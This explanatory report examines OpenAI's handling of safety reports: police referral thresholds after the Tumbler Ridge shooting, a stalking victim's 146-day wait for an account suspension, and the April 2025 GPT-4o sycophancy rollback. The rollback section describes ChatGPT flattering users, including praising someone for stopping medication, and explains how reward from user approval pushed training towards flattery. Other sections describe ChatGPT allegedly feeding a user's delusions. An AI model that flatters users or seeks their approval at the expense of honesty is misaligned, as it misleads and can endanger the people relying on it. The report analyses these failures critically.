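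Police may also need to reach OpenAI urgently. If a parent tells the RCMP that their son has discussed an attack on his school with ChatGPT, the officer needs to find out that night whether the conversations name a day and a target, and may need OpenAI to shut down the account. O'Leary did not offer a number for that officer to call. A named contact at OpenAI could agree to take such calls, but the letter does not commit the company to answering them, let alone within a set time. California, by contrast, requires Waymo to answer its emergency line within 30 seconds.

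Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to a contact point with the RCMP when he met Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 4 March. The minister's account of the meeting, quoted in Ernst's *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, does not mention police calling the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, explains how the company reviews threats and refers them to the police but does not mention the contact point. OpenAI's transparency page, which includes figures up to June, still directs government agencies to the Kodex portal.

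As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the RCMP appears to have announced that the contact is operating, or said who staffs it or whether police can use it to start a conversation. The portal is only for officials, so people who fear for their own safety, such as the stalking victim in the next section, have to report some other way.

### What Canada asked for and what it has legislated

Solomon wanted more than a contact point, and after the meeting in Ottawa he said he was disappointed that OpenAI had brought no substantial new measures (Bloomberg, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). Ministers threatened to change the law quickly if the company did not improve (Osman, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge*, 2026).

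O'Leary wrote in OpenAI's letter that the company would refer the June account to the police under its current criteria. OpenAI had loosened the criteria "several months" earlier, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer had to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. If that change came before 10 February, as the letter implies, rechecking accounts it had already banned might have led OpenAI to the shooter in time.

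In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Altman confirmed that a review was under way. OpenAI also agreed to report on its new systems for identifying high-risk and repeat offenders, and to consider how to involve Canadian experts in difficult cases. It does not appear to have published how many old cases it has since sent to the RCMP.

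The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. Fines could reach 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and could be higher for the most serious offences.

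However, the bill would not have required OpenAI to call the police. DLA Piper points out that it makes companies publish their policies and statistics but doesn't require them to report users. According to To Do Canada, chatbot companies would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis. A user who ignored the crisis service could therefore go on planning, and the police might not be told.

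The bill was at second reading in August, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), and does not appear to have passed by December. DLA Piper expects its rules to take years to come into force even if it passes soon, because many details depend on later regulations.

British Columbia wanted a stronger law. In February, Eby had called for a national threshold at which AI companies would have to report people who plan or threaten violence. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

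The province also sued OpenAI in California on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*). Kyla Lee, a Canadian lawyer, objects that a lawsuit is a slow and uncertain way to get companies to call the police. She argues that British Columbia could pass its own reporting law in a single legislative session, and would do better to pursue both the law and the lawsuit.

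Officials outside Canada have acted too. Bond reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over its failure to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers. The state's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

Much of the evidence about Tumbler Ridge is still not public. OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). More may soon become public, since The Logic, a Canadian business news site, reported on 4 December that a US judge had ordered the release of ChatGPT records in the litigation.

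### Where to set the threshold for a referral

OpenAI has conceded that someone planning an attack may never type out the details. The argument for referring people to the police earlier is that a company that waits for those details will miss some attackers. Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police about the June account.

It is much harder to know whether a call would have stopped the shooting. The RCMP would have received a report of violent conversations eight months before the attack. Its options would have depended on what else it knew and whether the conversations justified a search. The public evidence does not show whether the province's claim about one telephone call is right.

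A lower threshold also puts people who mean no harm at risk of being reported to police. OpenAI notes that users talk about violence in fiction, history and politics, and out of fear or anger. A police visit could be frightening for a novelist and dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI chose not to refer users to police if they threatened only themselves, partly for privacy reasons, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

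Catching more people who are planning attacks can mean wrongly flagging many more harmless users. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten million chatbot users, ten of whom are planning an attack. A strict rule catches three of the ten and wrongly flags about ten harmless users. A loose rule catches eight but wrongly flags about 1,000.

| Rule | Attackers referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real |
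|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Loose | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

The loose rule finds five more attackers but also refers 990 more harmless people to the police, or 198 for each extra attacker. Detectives who find nothing in a hundred leads in a row may stop taking them seriously, and could then overlook the eight real attackers.

Police may be able to manage the workload, depending on the rate of false alarms. At four hours a lead, the loose rule would take about 4,000 hours a year, or the time of two or three officers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless user in 1,000, it would take more than 20 officers. OpenAI does not publish its rate of false alarms or the number of users it refers to the police.

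Lawyers for the families allege that OpenAI did not report the June account because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands", according to The Standard. If so, volume alone is a weak excuse, since OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. But those reports are easier to justify, because an abusive image is usually illegal in itself, while a violent conversation may be fiction.

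Alan Mackworth, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of British Columbia, compares AI companies to teachers and doctors, who must report suspected child abuse. The comparison is imperfect, since a teacher knows the child and a reviewer at OpenAI sees only text from a stranger. But OpenAI's staff, not just a filter, had reviewed the June account and found it bad enough to ban. A duty to refer only accounts banned for apparent plans of violence would affect far fewer people than a duty to refer every flagged conversation, and would probably have covered this case.

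Eby argues that companies can't be trusted to set the threshold themselves when they face no consequences for getting it wrong. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only the people who profit from these safety systems are examining them.

Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article, argues that companies facing vague duties and large fines will monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. The bill does not order them to, but companies have an incentive to over-report if they can be fined for failing to report a conversation but not for reporting one unnecessarily. A law that set a clear threshold for disclosure and penalised careless disclosure would reduce the problem. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects,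 lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights at stake.

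## A stalking victim's report to OpenAI

In November 2025, a San Francisco woman emailed OpenAI to report that her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk and harass her. She says that someone at the company replied the next day that the matter was serious, and that she heard nothing more. OpenAI suspended the man's account 146 days after her email, once her lawyers had contacted the company's lawyers.

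The woman is suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. She could not use the reporting button inside ChatGPT because the account was not hers.

Most of what is public comes from two court filings by Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) and *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a request for an emergency order. No court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations in them are true. Doe had not seen the man's chat logs when she sued. She relied on material he had sent her, including emails with OpenAI that he had copied to her.

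### What OpenAI already knew about the account

Doe describes the man as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. After she ended their relationship, he allegedly had ChatGPT write dozens of reports on her psychology and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One report gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her a score of 26%.

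On 28 August 2025, OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons". Doe attributes the decision to an automated flag. He appealed, and OpenAI rejected the appeal the same day and said it would not consider another. The next day it wrote that it had deactivated the account incorrectly, apologised and restored his access. (A heading in the complaint puts the restoration two days later, but the email it quotes is from 29 August.) Doe alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety staff had reviewed the account and called the deactivation a mistake. OpenAI does not appear to have explained publicly what set off the flag or why it reversed the decision.

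He got his account back without his paid subscription, so he kept writing to the Trust and Safety team, which enforces OpenAI's rules. One of his emails linked to a ChatGPT report with Doe's full name in the title. On 31 August, the team replied with advice about logging in to the correct account. He answered that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers.

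If Doe describes these emails accurately, OpenAI received a document about her more than ten weeks before she complained. It is not known whether anyone opened the link. A company with hundreds of millions of users must get a lot of strange emails, and this one came from a customer asking for his subscription back, so an employee could understandably have treated it as a billing problem.

### The report and the threats that followed

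On 13 November, the man sent OpenAI an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" about supposed wrongdoing in the medical literature. He addressed it to Trust and Safety and general support, and blind-copied Doe. Later that day, she forwarded it to the same two addresses with her own report.

She gave his name and email address, which was enough for OpenAI to find the account. She called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", described the psychological reports and who had received them, offered to supply documents, and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. The passages of her report quoted in the complaint don't mention the August deactivation, although she knew about it from his emails.

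They also do not mention a screenshot he had sent her on 25 September, which showed that one of his conversations was titled "Violence list expansion". Doe did not notice the title at the time.

OpenAI replied from its support address. The reply, signed "Jomar" with no surname or contact details, called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said that OpenAI was carefully reviewing the information.

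| Date | What happened | Days after Doe's report |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Doe emails OpenAI | 0 |
| 14 November | Support replies | 1 |
| 15 November | The man leaves Doe a voicemail accusing her of harming young people | 2 |
| 30–31 December | He leaves threatening voicemails and sends an encoded message suggesting she may be dead | 47–48 |
| 6 January 2026 | He texts her: "Who is going to kill you?" | 54 |
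| By 19 January | Police arrest him | 67 at most |
| 8 April | A criminal court orders his release; OpenAI suspends his account, by its own account | 146 |
| 9 April | Doe sues | 147 |
| 13 April | A judge orders OpenAI to keep the account suspended | 151 |

OpenAI took one day to acknowledge the report and 146 days to contain the problem. It never wrote to Doe about the outcome, and her lawyers learned of the suspension from OpenAI's lawyers.

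OpenAI responded much faster to other requests about the same account. It rejected the man's appeal within hours and reversed that decision a day later. When Doe's lawyers wrote in April, it acted the same day or the next. Appeals and lawyers' letters probably go to staff whose job is to answer them, whereas Doe's email went to inboxes that also receive ordinary customer questions.

The man could use ChatGPT against Doe for only part of the 146 days. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, and a court found him incompetent to stand trial. He appears to have stayed in custody until April, presumably without ChatGPT, so he was free with an open account for at most 67 days after Doe's report.

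Suspending the account in November would not have stopped the voicemails or the text, which required only a phone. Doe alleges that he used ChatGPT to encode the 31 December message in Base64, a common way of encoding data, but many free tools can do that. A suspension would have stopped him from using ChatGPT to produce new reports about her. It might have done more if ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, as she alleges, but that is one of the hardest parts of her case to prove.

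### Where OpenAI's account conflicts with Doe's

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that "with current information, we've identified and suspended relevant user accounts". The rest of the statement describes efforts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress. The statement does not mention Doe's November report.

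Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) paraphrased the company as saying it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe's lawyers write that OpenAI agreed to suspend the account on 9 April, after they gave notice that they would ask for an emergency order. Counting to 9 April, containment took 147 days. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI locked the account on 8 April and its lawyers confirmed this the next day.

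The words "first informed" are harder to reconcile with the emails. If OpenAI's reply to Doe is genuine, her report reached the company in November. "The situation" might mean the man's release, which the court ordered on 8 April. In that case the statement would be accurate but omit the earlier warning. Or the people who suspended the account in April may never have heard of the November report. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing what its staff did with her email.

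### The emergency order

The criminal court released the man because the state had not moved him from jail to a mental health facility in time. The same day, Doe's lawyers wrote to OpenAI's lawyers asking the company to close his account for good, tell Doe if he tried to come back, warn the police and any other potential victims, and hand over his chat logs.

OpenAI agreed to suspend the account "pending a full review" and to take some steps to stop him from opening others. Its reluctance to hand over the logs is consistent with its rule requiring police to get a warrant. Doe's lawyers also believe that OpenAI gave prosecutors no help, but they do not say whether prosecutors asked for any. They suggest that the logs could have kept him confined. That seems doubtful, since by their own account the court released him because his transfer was delayed.

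Doe's lawyers told law professor Eugene Volokh that the man contacted her immediately after his release, despite the suspension, and that she had hired armed security, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (2026).

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Jay Edelson, one of those lawyers, said the judge had done in less than a business day what OpenAI "refused to do for months". OpenAI had already suspended the account by then, but the order got Doe the logs and stopped OpenAI from restoring the man's access, which it had done in August.

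The press does not appear to have reported the result of the 6 May hearing or anything the logs contained. The case may take years. Lawyers told a San Francisco judge in July that the roughly two dozen lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of contributing to suicide and other harm could soon double to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. It is unclear whether Doe's lawsuit is one of them.

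One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, the rule that can make a car owner liable for lending the car to someone they know is dangerous. She argues that OpenAI did the equivalent when it restored the account, and again when it left the account open after her report. Her lawyers also cite a California precedent that people must not expose others to unreasonable risk from a third person's foreseeable behaviour.

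The November email is central to both arguments because it is evidence of what OpenAI could foresee. In a Florida lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known in Doe's case, because she had named both the user and the target, although she had reported harassment and not a plan to kill.

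### Where the report could have been lost

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what happened to the email after 14 November. An employee may have read the account and decided that it broke no rule. Judging by the documents, the report could also have been lost in several places.

Doe wrote to two addresses, and support replied. Support staff may have assumed that Trust and Safety had its own copy and would take over, while Trust and Safety may have seen that support had answered. A company can avoid this by giving each report one owner, who keeps it until someone else accepts it.

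The complaint doesn't mention a case number, and without one, a victim can't easily add new evidence to an earlier report. Doe's email described harassment and severe distress, but the death threats came later, and the complaint doesn't describe a second message from her. A reviewer who had ranked the November report below an emergency might have raised its priority after 31 December if the same file had included the threats.

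The August flag should have made the report stand out, but it may have made the report easier to dismiss. OpenAI had recorded, or at least told the man, that deactivating his account was a mistake, so a reviewer who looked up the account could have found an apparently innocent customer whom the company had already wronged. To be useful later, a record should include the reason a decision was reversed as well as the result. Edelson PC asks the court to make OpenAI keep past flags on file and reverse them only after a documented review.

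Finally, OpenAI had little reason to tell Doe what it had decided. The complaint cites no California equivalent of the EU's duty to inform people who report illegal content. Doe asks for "prompt" escalation and review of credible stalking reports, but not for a specific deadline or a requirement that OpenAI reply to the victim. Even if the court granted everything Doe requests, OpenAI could still leave another victim waiting for an answer.

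### Why OpenAI could not simply take her word for it

A company that receives an accusation from a stranger does not know who is telling the truth. Former partners have obvious motives to lie, and stalkers sometimes present themselves as victims. In August, the man in this case told OpenAI that he had suffered "the greatest relational abuse" of his life, referring to Doe. If OpenAI closed accounts on accusation alone, he could have reported Doe through the same inbox and had any account of hers closed.

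OpenAI can read the conversations, so it has evidence that a telephone company or an email provider might lack. A search for Doe's name would have shown whether the man was generating scored reports about her, and OpenAI's rules prohibited harassment and this kind of profiling. But her name alone would prove little, because a real stalking victim might also mention an ex-partner hundreds of times while drafting a police statement or preparing for a custody hearing. The reports became harassment when he sent them to her family and colleagues, which he did outside ChatGPT. Doe had to supply evidence of that, and she had offered to.

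Another conversation title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", may have an innocent explanation. Doe's lawyers cite it as a sign of violent plans, but Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women deprives the fetus of oxygen. The complaint itself supports this reading, since its list of his files includes one on "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". "Violence list expansion" is harder to explain innocently, but the title alone does not show what the conversation contained.

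The accused user also has an interest in privacy and in being able to write. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) notes that Doe's application did not discuss whether an order would interfere with the man's freedom to use ChatGPT to create speech. OpenAI raised the issue at the hearing, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

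Volokh's main concern, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, is that the man was not a party to the case, so nobody heard his side before the judge cut off his access. Volokh accepts that an emergency order might be justifiable against someone who is seriously unwell and whom a court has found to have committed a crime, but he doubts that a judge should impose one in a separate lawsuit without hearing from that person.

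This objection applies to court orders. As Volokh says, OpenAI could have cut off the man's access itself without raising a First Amendment problem, because the amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If it had done so in November, he could have appealed to the company, as he had in August. Because OpenAI waited until a judge had to intervene, he had less chance to answer the accusation.

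### Checks that could serve both sides

A company can act on weaker evidence if its first step is temporary. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *H* the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the restriction would do to a user who is innocent. Restricting the account does more good than harm on average when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

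*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a real stalker with access for a week does 4 units of harm, and suspending an innocent user for that week does 1. The company should then suspend the account if it thinks the report is more than 20% likely to be true. A permanent ban protects the victim no better during that first week but might do an innocent user 16 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 80%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows why a company that is only half convinced can reasonably suspend an account while it investigates.

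Narrower restrictions burden an innocent user even less. OpenAI could have stopped ChatGPT from producing psychological assessments of Doe and still let the man write about sleep apnea. This restriction would also have been easier to defend against the argument from *Packingham*, which was about shutting people out of a service altogether. He might have got around it by using a nickname for Doe or a second account, so a reviewer would have needed to check whether it was working.

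The reviewer could test an accusation by asking for something specific, such as a copy of one report and the message that delivered it, and looking for the matching text in the accused user's account. This would be quicker and less intrusive than reading months of conversations. A protective order from a court would be stronger evidence, and Doe eventually obtained one. But requiring one at the start would exclude people who are still trying to get one or are afraid to go to court.

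The user should be able to appeal, ideally to someone other than the original reviewer. Deciding how much to tell the user about the accusation is harder. The user needs some detail to respond, but naming the person who complained could provoke retaliation. Leaving out the name may not help much when only one person could plausibly have complained. Volokh similarly points out that Doe's pseudonym cannot hide her from a man who already knows who she is.

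The person who reports should get a case number and a date for a decision. OpenAI's reply can be brief, because a stalker could file a false report to find out whether an ex-partner uses ChatGPT. The company could write that it had finished its review and taken any action its rules required, without confirming that the account existed. Doe would have learned little from such a message, but she would have known by, say, 20 November that she needed to go to the police or a lawyer rather than wait for OpenAI. If the company found a credible threat to her life, it would have reason to tell her more.

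### Routes for other people at risk

It is unclear whether OpenAI has changed how it handles reports like Doe's. Her lawyers cited OpenAI's February promises to Canada about police contacts and high-risk offenders, but those promises do not include a contact for potential victims. In the April statement, the spokesperson addressed ChatGPT's behaviour in conversations but did not say who reads reports from people outside those conversations.

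Another person has since sued OpenAI over someone else's conversations with ChatGPT. James Gates, a North Carolina man who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, claims that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to kill him. He sued the company and Sam Altman on 5 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. A reporting route would have helped Gates only if he had known about the conversations before the alleged poisoning. Doe knew about her stalker's conversations because the stalker kept sending her what ChatGPT had written.

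## User complaints and the ChatGPT rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained publicly that the chatbot had begun to flatter them absurdly. OpenAI withdrew the update responsible about four days after Sam Altman first agreed that something was wrong. Later that year, Jane Doe emailed the company privately about her stalker, and it took 146 days to suspend one account in response.

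Public complaints led OpenAI to roll back the ChatGPT update in April 2025 because many people saw the same fault at once and could show it to each other. The complaints did much less for people whose long private conversations with ChatGPT were feeding delusions.

### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have been honest. One user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of them for coming off their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

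OpenAI explained the episode twice, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. Altman's posts on X, which fill some gaps, appear in The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), in BGR and in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

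| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete. A user writes that the model feels "very yes-man like", and Altman agrees and promises a fix |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor usage and feedback, and by Sunday they conclude that the model is misbehaving |
| Late Sunday 27 April | Altman tells all his followers that ChatGPT is "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI changes the system prompt |
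| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins, at night by Altman's account |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the older version first, and paying users have it by late evening |

OpenAI took longest to recognise that the complaints described one fault serious enough to act on. This took about two days, from Altman's reply on Friday to the first change late on Sunday. The rollback started up to a day later and took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's May account describes the Sunday night change as "immediate action", which is accurate only if the response time is measured from Sunday rather than from Altman's reply.

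OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) used leaked copies to show that the old prompt had told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI could replace the prompt within hours, and it says that this removed much of the harm. But training had also changed the model itself. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that new instructions can't fully undo a habit a model has learned in training, according to *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025). The new prompt therefore limited the harm, but OpenAI still had to replace the model.

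Some users complained before the update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) quotes a user who called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met" on 18 April, a week before the release. The first fix came nine days after that post.

### Why the tests before release pointed the other way

OpenAI had tested the update in an A/B test, which compares users given a new version of a product with users of the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users in the test preferred the replies of the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

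The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the HH version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The team therefore had only its impressions to set against HH's good numbers, and OpenAI gave the numbers more weight.

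The numbers were misleading partly because of how OpenAI had trained the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

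An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. Let *w* be the weight on users' ratings, which leaves 1 − *w* for the primary signal. The total scores are:

Frank reply: 8(1 − *w*) + 5*w*

Flattering reply: 6(1 − *w*) + 9*w*

The frank reply scores higher at a weight of 0.1, by 7.7 to 6.3, but lower at 0.4, by 6.8 to 7.2. Once *w* passes one third, training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

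OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and the A/B test was a poor check on this because it also relied on approval, measured by thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. Users can also enjoy a compliment at first but be annoyed by the twentieth, which a rating of a single reply won't capture. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in April, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

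### Why many complaints moved OpenAI when one could not

When dozens of strangers post similar screenshots of gushing replies within days of a release, the most likely explanation is the model, since it is the one thing they share. A single complaint doesn't show that the model has changed, because replies vary by chance and ChatGPT adapts to custom instructions and past conversations.

The complaints also contained information that the ratings did not. A thumbs-down records only that someone disliked a reply, whereas people on X and Reddit described a pattern across many replies and named it. This saved OpenAI the work of identifying the pattern from individual reports, and Altman was reading the posts.

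OpenAI could also fix the problem easily by restoring the older model, which it still had, whereas acting on Doe's report required deciding which of two people was telling the truth. Customers were ridiculing OpenAI's main product, which gave the company a commercial reason to hurry. Doe's report about a stalker did not create that kind of pressure.

OpenAI did not publish how many people complained. In April 2025 it thanked everyone who spoke up, but its later description of the episode plays down their part. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed OpenAI later that year, the company described the rollback as a response to "our finding" that the update was overly flattering.

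### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two post-mortems, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- let some volunteers try new versions early;
- offer a choice of personalities;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

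Outsiders can check the last two promises. By the autumn of 2025, users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "quirky", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI has also announced small changes of tone. For example, its *Model Release Notes* include an entry for 22 January 2026 about making one model's default personality more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The entry lists no limitations, so in this case OpenAI announced the change but did not keep the other half of its promise.

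The promise to block releases matters most and is the hardest to verify. OpenAI does not appear to have announced holding back a model because of its personality. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions, so the company seems to have worked on the problem. But the pressure that favoured HH remains. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

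In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the new power to block releases but objects that OpenAI never promised to stop training on thumbs-up data. He would use such ratings only to assess a model, since a model rewarded for approval will learn whatever wins approval. He seems right about the danger, but giving up the data entirely would also discard evidence of real problems, since OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

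### What an ordinary user can do now

A user who finds a fault today can report it through several official routes. Security researchers have their own inboxes and bug bounties, but anyone can use the routes below.

| Route | What it accepts | What the company says about a reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: thumbs-down, then "Safety or Legal concern" | A reply in the user's own conversation | No time given |
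| OpenAI: web form | Illegal content and breaches of OpenAI's rules | The sender should get an acknowledgement |
| OpenAI: report button on a shared conversation | Harmful or illegal content, with no need to sign in | No time given |
| OpenAI: appeal form | Penalties against the user's own account or content | A "prompt" review, according to its UK page |
| Anthropic: thumbs-down button or user-safety inbox | Inaccurate, biased or harmful replies | Anthropic monitors the inbox |
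| Anthropic: separate web form | Shared Claude content that breaks its rules or local law | No time given |

OpenAI tells users who want to report a safety problem to press the thumbs-down button, select an issue and then choose the safety option. Someone who stops after pressing the button has probably only rated the reply.

The web form is the main route for anyone without an account. OpenAI's *Report Content* tells people they should receive a message confirming receipt. The only reply CCDH received when it tested the form didn't address why ChatGPT had produced the harmful material or offer a next step.

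The UK is the one country for which OpenAI gives a target in days. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, updated in July 2026, says the company aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, or longer for complex ones. OpenAI will reply only if it needs more information or has some to share, so a British user who hears nothing for a month can't tell whether it rejected the report, acted on it or lost it. For other users, OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (in English despite its title) offers review "as quickly as possible" and news of any action "as appropriate". It says staff "may" review flagged content, so a person won't necessarily read a report.

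Reaching a person directly is also difficult. A support chat begins with a virtual assistant, and a human may join if it can't solve the problem, according to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*. An AI agent answers phone calls, and it cannot file a report, transfer the caller to a person or start an escalation, according to OpenAI's *AI phone support*. A caller with an emergency must complete a separate form to report it. On OpenAI's community forum in November 2026, users complained of endless automated replies and of support tickets that closed when they answered them. These threads show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because satisfied customers rarely start them.

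Sending several reports may not help either. OpenAI lists duplicate cases among the messages that disrupt its support service, and says it may combine related requests or limit a sender's traffic. These measures are reasonable for spam, but someone in Doe's position, facing new threats, would have good reason to write twice.

Anthropic asks people to report safety problems by email, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. Its usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, mentions the inbox and the thumbs-down button together. Anthropic does not promise in these instructions that a person will reply. It also handles appeals from banned users and publishes how many it processes.

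Google's Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok have rating buttons too, but a button is little evidence of what happens after someone presses it. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for each company's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI or Anthropic. It mostly found material on other subjects. Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities, and Meta's quarterly integrity reports cover its social platforms, not its most advanced models. xAI said it aimed for public transparency about its risk policies.

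OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans, with on-call staff and thresholds for escalation. The Chinese developer Z.ai claimed that it could roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, half the time OpenAI took in April, and that it had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Neither company's answer includes a time limit for replying to a member of the public. OpenAI's ten-day target for Britain is an improvement, but it covers only the review, not the reply.

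### What public outcry misses

The rollback is evidence that these slow private channels matter, even though a public row can move OpenAI in four days. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March that staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman's own post had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor.

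OpenAI had also received a private warning in March, a month before the outcry, when Altman and other executives got a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. The senders were delighted, so their emails did not read as complaints, and a batch of emails can't show how common a problem is. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for users in psychological distress. GPT-5 arrived about five months after the emails.

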